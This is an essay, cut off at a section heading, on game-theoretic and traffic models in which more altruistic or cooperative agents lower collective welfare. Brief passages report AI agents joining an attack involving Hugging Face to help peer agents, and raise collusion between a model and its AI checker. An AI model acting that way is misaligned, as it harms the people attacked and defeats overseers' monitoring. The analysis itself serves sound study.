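# Whether more cooperative individual agents can make collective outcomes worse

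## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

A group can end up worse off when its members become kinder, more helpful or more willing to cooperate. Economists, traffic engineers, biologists and, more recently, AI researchers have described such cases, many of them in mathematical models. These cases are exceptions, since groups of people, animals or machines usually do better when their members help one another, and much of economics, biology and moral philosophy deals with how to encourage such help.

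An everyday example comes from the London Underground, where passengers by convention stand on the right of an escalator and leave the left free for anyone in a hurry. At Holborn station the escalators rise 23.4 metres and few people want to walk that far, so much of the left side used to run empty while a crowd waited below. For three weeks in late 2015, staff asked passengers to stand on both sides. An escalator that had carried about 2,500 people between 8.30 and 9.30 in the morning then carried about 3,250, according to *London Underground to pilot new escalator arrangement at Holborn Tube station*, by Transport for London (TfL). After a six-month trial in 2016, Reynolds (2017), in *The Results Of The Holborn Standing-Only Escalator Trial Are In*, reported 151 passengers a minute on the standing-only escalators against 115 on the ordinary one. TfL expected a gain only on escalators higher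 than about 18.5 metres, and the few who would have walked lose some time. Still, a passenger at Holborn who keeps the left side clear helps a walker close behind but lengthens the wait for many more people in the queue.

The trial changed the instructions but not the passengers' manners, so it is not quite the comparison at issue here. For that, we keep the agents, their options and the payoffs for every combination of choices the same, but make one, some or all of the agents more cooperative. Once everyone's behavior has settled, we check whether collective welfare has gone up or down. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) pose nearly this question in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* and call a fall in welfare "altruistic perversity". We compare welfare with that of the same group when its members are selfish, not with an ideal that neither group reaches.

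Collective welfare here means the sum of the material payoffs of everyone whose interests count in the comparison. The sum includes only material payoffs because otherwise altruism would look beneficial by definition. Economists often model an altruist as an agent that maximises its own payoff plus some fraction of other people's. Povey (2014) points out in *The Limits to Altruism* that raising this fraction raises everyone's total satisfaction even if nobody acts differently.

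### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a conflict between individual and group interest. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working with the RAND Corporation, ran it as an experiment in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor who holds two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

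A gentler version appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the cap or give it away. Say that the cap each already has is worth 1 to its owner and the other cap is worth 2. The payoffs, with Bill's first, are then:

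| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill gets 1 more by keeping than by giving, whatever Rose does, and the same holds for Rose. Keeping is defection, the action that benefits oneself at the group's expense. If both defect, they get 1 each, whereas they would get 2 each if both gave. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

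Altruism solves this particular problem. A gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2, so an agent will give if it weighs the other's payoff more than half as much as its own. Every gift raises the total payoff by 1, whatever the other player does. Anyone who thinks of cooperation through games like this one will find it hard to see how more of it could make the collective outcome worse.

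### Four things called "cooperative"

The question is difficult partly because "cooperative" can refer to several different properties. One is a high altruism level. An agent's altruism level is the weight it puts on others' payoffs relative to its own, regardless of what those others do. An altruist in this sense will still withhold a gift if the loss outweighs the gain.

An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever others do. Suppose Bill and Rose play the cap game ten times, with fresh caps each time, and Bill always gives while Rose always keeps. Bill ends with 0 and Rose with 30. An agent's exploitability is the amount others can gain at its expense because of how it is disposed to act, and Bill's is as high as the game allows.

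A reciprocator cooperates with cooperators and either withholds cooperation from defectors or punishes them. If Bill gives in the first round and then copies Rose's last move, while Rose always keeps, she earns 12 instead of 30 and he earns 9. If both played Bill's strategy, each would earn 20, so Rose now has a selfish reason to give.

The last property is readiness to help or agree, which means doing what others ask and accepting their proposals. Many people mean this when they call a colleague or an AI assistant cooperative. It need not involve concern for anyone's welfare, and its effect depends heavily on who is asking and what they ask for.

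These properties can conflict. A reciprocator must be willing to let a defector suffer, which a strong altruist may find hard. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, therefore lists altruism, exploitability, trustworthiness and the sanctioning of third parties as separate traits of AI agents, and does not claim that any of them is desirable in itself. Whether a trait is desirable depends on the agent's other traits and on where people deploy the agent.

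### Disposition, behaviour and outcome

A second confusion comes from conflating what an agent is disposed to do, what it does, and what happens as a result. Povey separates the three. A motive may be altruistic or not, an action may look altruistic or not, and the result may be good or bad for society, which gives eight combinations. One is Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which selfish motives and selfish-looking actions have a good result. The most important one here is where a sincerely altruistic motive leads to an altruistic action and the result is bad for the group.

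Inferring a disposition from behaviour is hard even in a controlled test. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) put five AI models into seven settings where they could help or comfort another model. They were testing for a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for the others' own sake. The models often behaved as if they had it, but a model that helped in one setting did not necessarily help in another. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up its places in a shared queue for computing time so that another agent could work, yet it never comforted a peer struggling with a difficult proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered that peer practical help most often. Cassel and colleagues call what they measured "apparent" regard, because a model might share resources as a means to a larger goal, or add protections to an experiment out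 of a general aversion to anything resembling harm.

Simple games have two further problems. The classic ones are well known and probably appear in models' training data. The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns that an agent that is bad at pursuing goals may look cooperative only because it fails to take advantage of anyone.

Cassel and colleagues discuss an incident that involves all three levels, in which AI agents joined an attack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an AI evaluation group, found that agents took part from "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. The behaviour was self-sacrificing, and the aim was bad. The disposition remains unclear, because the agents may have regarded the whole swarm as a single self, in which case they were not helping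 others.

### When everyone shares the same goal

One general result favours altruism. Suppose every agent cares only about the same quantity, W, and W correctly measures the welfare of everyone who counts. Then the combination of choices that makes W as large as possible is a Nash equilibrium. W is already at its maximum, so no agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit the point to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who made it in 1972. In the cap game, if Bill and Rose both care about the total, each values the outcome at 4 when both give, 3 when only one gives and 2 when neither does, so both will give.

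But the proof shows only that the best outcome is *an* equilibrium, and there may be others. *Group-Based Reasons for Action* isolates the problem with a game called High-Low, in which two players get 10 if both choose High, 6 if both choose Low and 0 if they differ. Their interests coincide completely, yet if each expects the other to choose Low, Low is the right choice for both, and they stay at 6. The philosopher Donald Regan gave an example with the same structure, in which two agents, Whiff and Poof, must each decide whether to push a button. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that if neither pushes, each has done the best thing available given what the other did, but together they have failed to reach the best outcome.

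Emmons and colleagues give an example with two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both serve the same group. If each taxi tosses a coin, the average payoff is 1.5, and neither taxi can improve on it alone. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, applies the same idea to people who want to do good. Many talented graduates may each reason that working on political reform is unlikely to do much good unless others join them, and so take a well-paid job and donate to charity. Had they all gone into politics, Hayward supposes, reform might well have succeeded and done more good.

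These examples show that altruists can fall short of the best outcome, but not that they do worse than selfish agents would, because selfish agents face the same trap when payoffs are already identical. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. This result needs the same caution because it mixes two effects. A single agent removes the coordination problem by choosing everything at once, and it also works for everybody instead of for one user.

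Altruists can lower welfare when only some agents are altruistic. Hill and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each, while a cooperator who meets a defector gets 1 and the defector gets 22. In a large population of selfish agents who meet at random, everyone defects and gets 20. If half the population is instead fully altruistic and all the altruists cooperate, the altruists average 11, the selfish half averages 21, and the overall mean drops to 16, a loss of 20%. An altruist who switched to defection alone would gain 10, but its partners would lose 11 on average, so each altruist is right to keep cooperating if the others don't change. If all the altruists defected together, the mean would return to 20. That is also an equilibrium, so the harm is possible but not certain.

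Even a wholly altruistic population can get stuck near 16 in this game, with about 47% cooperating. That equilibrium is fragile because a small shift in either direction would move the altruists away from it, so the half-and-half case is more convincing. Hill and colleagues prove that in two-choice games of this kind, altruists can lower welfare only if they are numerous enough and the welfare function is convex. Convexity means roughly that a mix of cooperators and defectors does worse than a weighted average of the all-cooperating and all-defecting results. Mixing selfish and altruistic drivers can similarly make outcomes worse on some road networks.

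Most people who care about others still care more about themselves, and the proof does not cover this partial altruism. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, a 2006 essay, uses a simple model to show that agents who give others' welfare some weight, but less than their own, can produce lower total welfare than selfish agents, even with no coordination problem. So total welfare need not rise at every step from selfishness to full altruism. More altruism is also not always better where good behaviour depends on the threat of punishment, because kind agents may be reluctant to punish.

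Cooperative agents can also make outcomes worse through honest mistakes about consequences. Suppose two friends consider a larger flat that would cost each of them an extra 120 a month and is worth 100 to each. Each adds 40 to that value because the other would enjoy the flat, and they agree to move. Each has counted the friend's enjoyment but not the friend's extra rent, and both end up 20 a month worse off. Two selfish flatmates would not have moved. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises a related worry that quirks harmless in one AI agent might compound into bad results across many.

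The remaining gap concerns whose welfare counts. The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma do best by keeping silent together, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version they have been arrested for robbing a bank, and the bank's customers might prefer a confession. The customers are outsiders, because the game adds up only the suspects' welfare. Povey describes altruism within a nation, a trade union or a business lobby that lets its members act together at the expense of everyone else, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats collusion between firms as the same kind of harm. Some AI safety methods have one model check another's work, and they fail if the two collude, although Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has yet established a link between such collusion and models' regard for each other's welfare. In cases like these, cooperation may achieve what its members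 hope for, and whether it lowers collective welfare depends on whether the total includes outsiders.

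## One-shot games in which helping lowers total welfare

Every gift in the cap game raised total welfare, because the receiver gained 2 and the giver lost only 1. A gift lowers total welfare when the giver loses more than the receiver gains, and this can happen even between agents who meet only once.

### Presents that cost more than they are worth

Suppose each of two people can buy the other a present. It costs the buyer 10 and is worth 7 to the person who gets it. The payoffs, with the first person's listed first, are:

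| | **Second gives** | **Second does not** |
|---|---|---|
| **First gives** | −3, −3 | −10, 7 |
| **First does not** | 7, −10 | 0, 0 |

If both give, each ends at minus 3. If neither gives, both stay at 0. Whatever the other does, a selfish person does better by not giving, and this time not giving is also best for the pair.

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn named this game the altruist's dilemma in 1991. In *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (1996), he defines it by the order of four payoffs. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating alone. The prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S. The altruist's dilemma reverses the two middle payoffs, so T > P > R > S. Selfish players face no dilemma in this game, but if each player does what the other would like, both end up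 worse off than if they had both defected.

The same situation can produce either game. A prisoner's dilemma becomes an altruist's dilemma when the value of a shared good falls below the cost of contributing to it. In the example of the presents, this happens when each is worth less than 10 to its receiver. If each were worth 13, an exchange would leave both people 3 better off.

Heckathorn gives an example from his extended family. The senior members decided that the adults were spending too much on presents for one another, so they had each adult draw one name from a hat and buy one present for that person. The new rule limited the number of presents without requiring anyone to become less generous.

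In this game, concern for others lowers the total only if the giver counts the other player's payoff for more than their own or gets the numbers wrong. An agent with altruism level *a* gives when 7*a* is more than 10, so *a* has to be above about 1.43. Someone who weighs both payoffs equally refuses, because the other player's gain of 7 is smaller than their own loss of 10, while someone who considers only the other player's gain gives. More generally, if a gift takes *c* from the giver and adds *b* to the recipient's payoff, the agent gives when *ab* > *c*, and the gift raises the total when *b* > *c*. If *a* is at most 1, any gift that meets the first condition also raises the total.

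In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two "pure altruists", who give no weight to their own interests. Each can either take a larger benefit or give the other a smaller one. Both give, so each ends up with less than if both had taken the larger benefit. Impartial benevolence, which Parfit defines as equal concern for everyone including oneself, avoids this result.

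The problem is therefore the motive when givers ignore their own losses. I suspect that givers more often misjudge what a present is worth. A buyer who cares equally about both people will still buy a present if they think it is worth 12 to the receiver, and when both people do this, each loses 3. A custom of giving can also lead selfish people to buy presents. Each gains 7 from the other's present, so each has a reason to complain when none arrives, and if complaining works, both will buy.

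People may enjoy giving, and a present may be worth more than its resale price, but the material payoffs compared here don't include that enjoyment. Parfit allows for something like this when he remarks that the gap between the two benefits may have to be large, since what is good for people depends partly on what they care about. Heckathorn's relatives evidently did not think the enjoyment justified the expense.

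### A donor who is known to help

In the Samaritan's dilemma, which the economist James Buchanan described in 1975, one person's kindness affects what the other does, unlike in the exchange of presents. In the summary by ProMarket, an economics publication based at the University of Chicago, a benevolent person gives money to someone in need, who takes it and does not work. (Parfit uses the same name for an unrelated problem, in which strangers help each other too little.)

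The following payoffs are illustrative and not Buchanan's own. Help costs the donor 4. Without help, the recipient gets 5, net of effort, if he works and 0 if he doesn't. With help, he gets 6 if he works and 7 if he doesn't, because the extra income is no longer worth the effort. The donor's payoff comes first.

| | **Recipient works** | **Recipient does not** |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor refuses** | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
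| **Donor helps** | −4, 6 | −4, 7 |

A selfish donor never helps, so the recipient works and total welfare is 5. If the recipient knows the donor will help whatever happens, working yields the recipient 6 and staying idle yields 7, so the recipient stays idle and total welfare drops to 3.

A donor who weighs the recipient's payoff equally with her own, and decides after seeing whether he has worked, does no better. If he has worked, helping would cut the total from 5 to 2, so she refuses. If he hasn't, helping raises it from 0 to 3, so she helps. He can foresee both responses, so he expects 5 if he works and 7 if he doesn't. He stays idle, and the total is again 3. Equal concern protected against a lower total in the exchange of presents, but here an equally concerned donor produces a lower total than a selfish one, even though she makes the best available choice at every step.

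In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (reprinted in 2025), Buchanan distinguishes active and passive versions of the dilemma. In the active version, the donor prefers to help regardless of what the recipient does. In the passive version, she, like the discriminating donor above, prefers to help only if he does not work.

According to ProMarket, Buchanan objected less to the lost output than to the asymmetry of a relationship in which one side helps and the other makes no effort. His remedy was "strategic courage", the willingness to refuse help now and watch the recipient suffer so that the recipient will work later. He thought modern people had grown too soft for it. He saw the same structure in cases that don't involve kindness, such as an owner who lets thefts continue because enforcing her rights would cost more than she loses.

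Dughera and Marciano (2023), in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, added altruism explicitly to Buchanan's model and found that it does not account for the dilemma unless the donor also dislikes helping someone who gives nothing back. Total welfare can fall without this displeasure, as in the table above, but it is needed to explain why Buchanan's donor is dissatisfied. In an earlier version, *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, they report that more altruistic donors are less likely to show the strategic courage Buchanan wanted.

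The donor in the table wishes both people well and has added up their payoffs correctly, but she has no way to coordinate her present and future choices. Schmidtchen, in *To Help or not to Help* (1999), calls this a time-inconsistency problem. The donor would like to announce that she will refuse, but once the recipient is idle and hungry, refusing only makes things worse. Of the solutions Schmidtchen examines, including punishment in a repeated game, only handing the decision to an agent works. An administrator who was ordered to refuse and had no discretion would bring the total back to 5.

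The order of moves also matters. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra 2007) models one altruist and several selfish agents. It contrasts the Samaritan's dilemma, where the altruist gets her best outcome only by moving first, with a result about selfish children and altruistic parents, where she gets it only by moving last. Moving first helps the donor in the table only if she cannot help again later, and she finds it hard to commit to that.

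The main reply to Buchanan is that many recipients cannot work. Helping one of them raises the total from 0 to 3. If the donor cannot tell who is able to work, always helping gives a total of 3 per recipient, while always refusing gives 5 for each one who can work and 0 for each one who can't. Helping everyone is therefore better if more than 40% are unable to work. ProMarket calls the phenomenon frequent but admits that the evidence is not always clear. The table can't be used to tell whether a given programme does harm unless we know what recipients would have done without it.

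### Loyalty to one's own people

Parfit's best-known cases concern people who care more about some others than about the rest. Most of us think that parents owe more to their own children, and lawyers to their own clients. Suppose two parents cannot communicate, and each parent's child faces two harms, one of size 4 and one of size 6. (The sizes are invented. Parfit says only that one harm is somewhat greater.) Each parent can save either their own child from the smaller harm or the other's child from the larger one. Saving one's own child spares that child 4, whatever the other parent does. But if both parents do this, each child suffers 6, when each would have suffered only 4 if both parents had saved the other's child.

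Parfit calls a morality "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone follows it successfully, each person's own moral aims are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. His examples include governments that put their own citizens first and the lawyers of the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma. If each lawyer does the best for their own client, both clients confess. In Parfit's version, they then serve ten years each instead of the two they would serve if both stayed silent.

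Partial altruism still leads to a better outcome here than selfishness, though a worse one than impartial concern. If both parents cared about neither child and did nothing, each child would suffer 10. Loyalty cuts that to 6, and impartial concern would cut it to 4.

Parfit's fishermen come closer to a real reversal. They are poor, the stocks are shrinking, and each man can feed his children slightly better by catching more. Suppose there are eight families, and an extra fishing trip lowers a father's own welfare by 3 because of the effort, raises his children's by 5, and lowers that of the children in each of the seven other families by 1. A man who cared only about himself would stay in port. A father who gives his children's welfare the same weight as his own goes out, since 5 is more than 3. Each trip lowers total welfare by 5. If all eight fathers go, the children in each family gain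 5 from their own father's trip and lose 7 from the others', and each father loses 3.

These fathers correctly count the effects on the people they care about, but they care about too few people. Parfit's remedy is to revise ordinary morality. Ideally, all the fathers would restrain themselves. If some won't, each should still do so provided that enough others do, where "enough" is the smallest number *k* at which the children of those who hold back do better than if nobody had. Here *k* is seven, because those children lose 1 instead of 2 when one boat is at sea, but still lose 2 when two boats are out. A father can follow this rule without loving other people's children any more than before, as long as he makes his restraint conditional on that of the other fathers.

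In *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, Hammerton (2020) defends revisions of this kind. He notes that Parfit made a significant concession to his critics in 1986, and lists four philosophers (Bart Gruzalski, Arthur Kuflik, Lanning Sowden and Kieran Setiya) who think the revisions unnecessary because ordinary morality already has rules that prevent such results. The objection seems plausible to me as a defence of ordinary morality, since few people would accuse a father of betraying his children by agreeing to a fishing quota. It is weaker when fishermen cannot reach an agreement or trust one.

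Duties can produce the same pattern without any special love. Hammerton discusses an example from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless treated. Each has a drug that will prevent one killing if its owner takes it, or two if the other person does. If each person's overriding duty is to minimise the killings they personally commit, each takes their own drug and kills two children. If they had given each other the drugs, each would have killed only one.

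Parfit suspects that even universal impartial benevolence could have bad effects. He imagines a population of "pure do-gooders", who always try to make the outcome as good as possible. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as those involved in loving particular people or working well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on them. They would lose this happiness even if every act they chose was the best one available. They might also deceive themselves. For example, someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best.

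Parfit thinks this worry is probably right but does not try to prove it. He compares pure do-gooders with people who have the best possible motives, not with people as they are, so a world of pure do-gooders might still be better than ours. He adds that a few more of them may well do good in the actual world, where there is much preventable suffering.

### When anyone can act alone

Impartial people can also lower total welfare by joining a rescue that already has enough helpers. In one of Parfit's cases, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. There are five potential rescuers, one of whom could instead save ten people elsewhere. If that person claims an equal share of the credit for a joint rescue, going to the platform counts as saving 20 people, which is more than ten. All five therefore go to the platform,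 and ten people die who could have been saved, since the other four were enough to rescue the miners.

That count is wrong, because the fifth rescuer makes no difference on the platform and could save ten lives elsewhere. But if all five could help elsewhere, and each leaves believing the other four will stay, the miners drown. The rescuers therefore need a way to decide who leaves. Even if they don't have one, the outcome is no worse than if all five had stayed home.

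*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which well-meaning agents can cause harm. Several agents could each start a project that affects everyone. Each wants it to go ahead only if it serves the common good, and judges this independently, with errors that are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Since one agent is enough to start the project, whether it goes ahead depends on the most optimistic estimate, not the average. If each agent has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* agents will start it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

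Suppose a project's true value is −1, and the errors in agents' estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An agent mistakenly starts the project when its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent starts it is 29% with two agents, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

The same agents will also start good projects, so these figures alone do not show that welfare falls. Suppose starting a project has a small private cost, just enough to keep selfish agents from ever doing it, so a selfish group stays at 0. Suppose also that one project in three is worth +1 to the group and the other two are worth −1. Ignoring the private cost, a single altruist who starts a project whenever her estimate is positive brings the group an average of 0.17 per project. Five altruists acting independently bring it −0.05,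 less than the selfish group's 0, because they start nearly all the good projects and 58% of the bad ones. The result depends on bad projects being common. If half the projects were good, the five altruists would average about 0.21.

The five have good motives and unbiased estimates, but they lack coordination, which a vote can supply. If they start a project only when a majority favours it, they start a bad one about 3% of the time, and their average rises to 0.30. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They could share information, defer to laws or customs, or hold a vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the risk in the example back down to 16%.

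Agents who cannot communicate can require stronger evidence before they act. One agent's decision matters only if all the others have held back, which is itself a reason to doubt the project. In a version of the model where projects are good or bad with equal probability, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent should act only if its estimate of the project's value is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, likewise rejects the idea that the curse affects every kind of agent. The curse is therefore partly due to agents who don't take into account what the others' inaction implies.

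The clearest historical case in the 2016 paper is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin is an imperfect example of an altruist, though, because he wanted the rabbits for hunting.

The main objection also comes from history. Many advances began with people who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede this point. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been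 so deferential that they benefited from some excess initiative. Both answers are reasonable, but neither establishes whether a particular group today has too much initiative or too little.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious where no such safeguards exist: with rare catastrophes, weak regulation (he mentions 1920s governments, which were not set up to deal with leaded petrol) and new technologies. He placed future AI in all three groups. In the example of the five altruists, if later checks stopped four out of five bad projects before they did any damage and let the good ones through, the average would rise from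 −0.05 to about 0.26, even with the altruists as eager as before.

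## Traffic models: what happens when only some agents are altruistic

Each car on a busy road slows the cars around it, and a selfish driver has no reason to take that into account. Because researchers can measure the resulting delay in minutes, road traffic has become the standard setting for calculating the harm from selfishness and, more recently, from a mixture of selfish and altruistic drivers. Such a mixture could arise if a company programmed self-driving cars to choose routes for everyone's benefit while people in other cars kept choosing for themselves.

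Collective welfare in these models includes everyone on the road. Travel time is the only payoff, so lower total travel time means higher welfare.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that a new road can slow down everyone who uses a network. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, some through town A and some through town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* cars use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. Each route has one narrow road and one wide one. The drivers split evenly, because anyone on a busier route would switch, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

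Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all, so a driver can use both narrow roads and neither wide one. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide one. Every selfish driver therefore takes the shortcut, and every journey takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would need 85. The shortcut has added 15 minutes to everyone's journey, and closing it would help them all. Closing a road has reportedly helped drivers in some real cities.

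This is a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players, so altruism ought to help. In these models, an altruist is a driver who counts their own delay plus the delay they impose on others. An extra car on a narrow road with *T* other cars spends *T*/100 minutes on it and delays each of the others by a hundredth of a minute, adding another *T*/100 minutes in total. An altruist therefore treats the road as if it took *T*/50 minutes. A wide road still counts as 45 minutes, because extra cars don't slow it. In general, if a road carrying traffic *x* has delay *ℓ*(*x*), the altruist's cost is *ℓ*(*x*) + *xℓ*′(*x*), where *ℓ*′ is the rate at which delay rises with traffic. Economists call this the marginal cost, and choosing routes by it is called marginal-cost routing.

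If all 4,000 drivers were altruists, 500 would use the shortcut and 1,750 would take each of the old routes. Each narrow road would then carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes. Altruists count that as 45, the same as a wide road, so none wants to switch. Shortcut users take 45 minutes and the others take 67.5. The average is about 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the shortcut opened and the lowest possible.

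A mixed population also does well on this network. If half the drivers are altruists, the 2,000 selfish ones take the shortcut and the altruists stay on the old routes. The narrow roads then take 30 minutes each, so selfish drivers arrive after 60 minutes and altruists after 75, an average of 67.5. Even the altruists arrive 5 minutes sooner than they would if everybody were selfish. The average falls with each additional altruist until it reaches its minimum, when 3,500 of the 4,000 drivers are altruists.

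### Altruists make room and selfish drivers take it

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, describes a network where the same mixture does harm. Three roads join the same two places. Call them the mountain road, which always takes 2 hours; the bridge, which takes 2*x* hours when a fraction *x* of all traffic uses it; and the tunnel, which always takes 1 hour. Half the drivers can't use the tunnel. (The names are invented, but one could imagine a tunnel operator that doesn't admit self-driving cars.)

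Suppose first that everyone is selfish. The drivers without access to the tunnel all use the bridge, which then carries half the traffic and takes an hour. The others use the tunnel, which also takes an hour. The average journey is 1 hour, and no other arrangement would shorten it.

Now suppose the drivers without access to the tunnel become altruists. With half the traffic on the bridge, an altruist who crosses it spends 1 hour and delays other drivers by a total of 1 hour. The sum is the same as the 2 hours the mountain road takes, so the altruists are willing to go over the mountain. As they leave, the bridge takes less than an hour, and selfish drivers switch from the tunnel until it takes an hour again. In the end, all the altruists spend 2 hours on the mountain road, all the selfish drivers spend 1 hour on the bridge, and the tunnel is empty. The average travel time is now 1.5 hours.

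Each altruist has given up an hour, and nobody has gained anything. The selfish drivers could already get through the tunnel in an hour, and they filled the room on the bridge until it was no faster than the tunnel.

The altruists don't make the mistake Parfit's rescuers made by counting shares of the credit. If one altruist returned to the bridge and everyone else kept the same route, that driver would save an hour and delay the others by a total of an hour. But if all the altruists returned, the selfish drivers would go back to the tunnel and the average travel time would fall to 1 hour. Marginal-cost routing treats other drivers' routes as fixed, but here the selfish drivers' routes depend on what the altruists do.

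In Brown's example, the altruists are indifferent between the bridge and the mountain road, so some or all of them could stay on the bridge. The network therefore has other equilibria, with average travel times anywhere from 1 to 1.5 hours. But the harm does not depend on this tie. If the mountain road took 1.9 hours, every altruist would strictly prefer it, and the only equilibrium would have an average of 1.45 hours.

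Putting one operator in charge of all the altruistic cars doesn't necessarily help either. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, prove that the operator reaches the same equilibria as altruists who choose separately if delays are convex, meaning that each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before it. The operator chooses at the same time as the selfish drivers, so it takes their routes as given, just as a single altruist does. An operator that could commit its cars to the bridge in advance would do better, because the selfish drivers would then choose the tunnel. The donor in the Samaritan's dilemma had the same trouble committing in advance.

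### How much harm is possible

Two ratios measure these losses. The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total travel time. The perversity index is the worst-case ratio of total travel time with some altruists present to total travel time when everyone is selfish. An index of 1 means that altruists do not increase total travel time on any network in the class under study.

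The usual example for the price of anarchy has two roads, one that always takes an hour and one that takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the traffic uses it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, because it is never slower than the first, and each spends an hour. An even split would give the lowest possible average, 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the selfish average to the lowest one, here 4/3. No network whose delays increase linearly with traffic has a higher ratio when all drivers are selfish and each is a negligible part of the traffic.

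Brown's theorem covers series-parallel networks. A single road is series-parallel, and so is any network made by joining two series-parallel networks end to end or side by side. Some drivers are fully altruistic, the rest are fully selfish, and the two groups may have access to different routes. If delays are polynomials of degree *p* (linear delays have *p* = 1) and a fraction *s* of the traffic is selfish, Brown proves that the perversity index is:

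- 1 + *ps* when at most half the traffic is selfish;
- 1 + *p*(1 − *s*) when more than half is selfish.

The index peaks at 1 + *p*/2 when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. For linear delays this peak is 1.5, which the bridge and tunnel example reaches.

The formula combines two limits on the loss. On a series-parallel network, selfish drivers as a group never lose time when other drivers become altruists, so any loss falls on the altruists. With delays of degree *p*, a route's marginal cost is at most *p* + 1 times its delay, so an altruist's journey can become at most *p* + 1 times as long as before. If few drivers are altruists, few journeys can lengthen this way. If nearly all of them are altruists, they come close to the best arrangement on their own, and the few selfish drivers can't take up much of the road space they leave free. The two limits are equal when half the drivers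 are altruists.

With linear delays, the worst mixed population (1.5) is further from the best possible outcome than the worst selfish population (4/3). This holds whenever altruists make up between a third and two thirds of the traffic. The gap widens as delays get steeper. Traffic planners widely use a US Bureau of Public Roads formula in which delay usually rises with the fourth power of traffic. For polynomials of that degree, the perversity index peaks at 3, while the price of anarchy with only selfish drivers is about 2.15.

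Brown's paper compares the worst networks for each population, and these are different networks, so its title is easy to misread. On the two roads with delays of 1 and *x*, travel time reaches its best possible average, 45 minutes, when half the drivers are altruistic. The altruists take the road with the fixed delay, and the selfish drivers take the other. Gupta and Banerjee (2019), in *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic*, work out the intermediate cases. Total travel time is about 8% above the optimum when a quarter of the drivers are altruistic, compared with 33% when none are.

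### Where altruists cannot do harm

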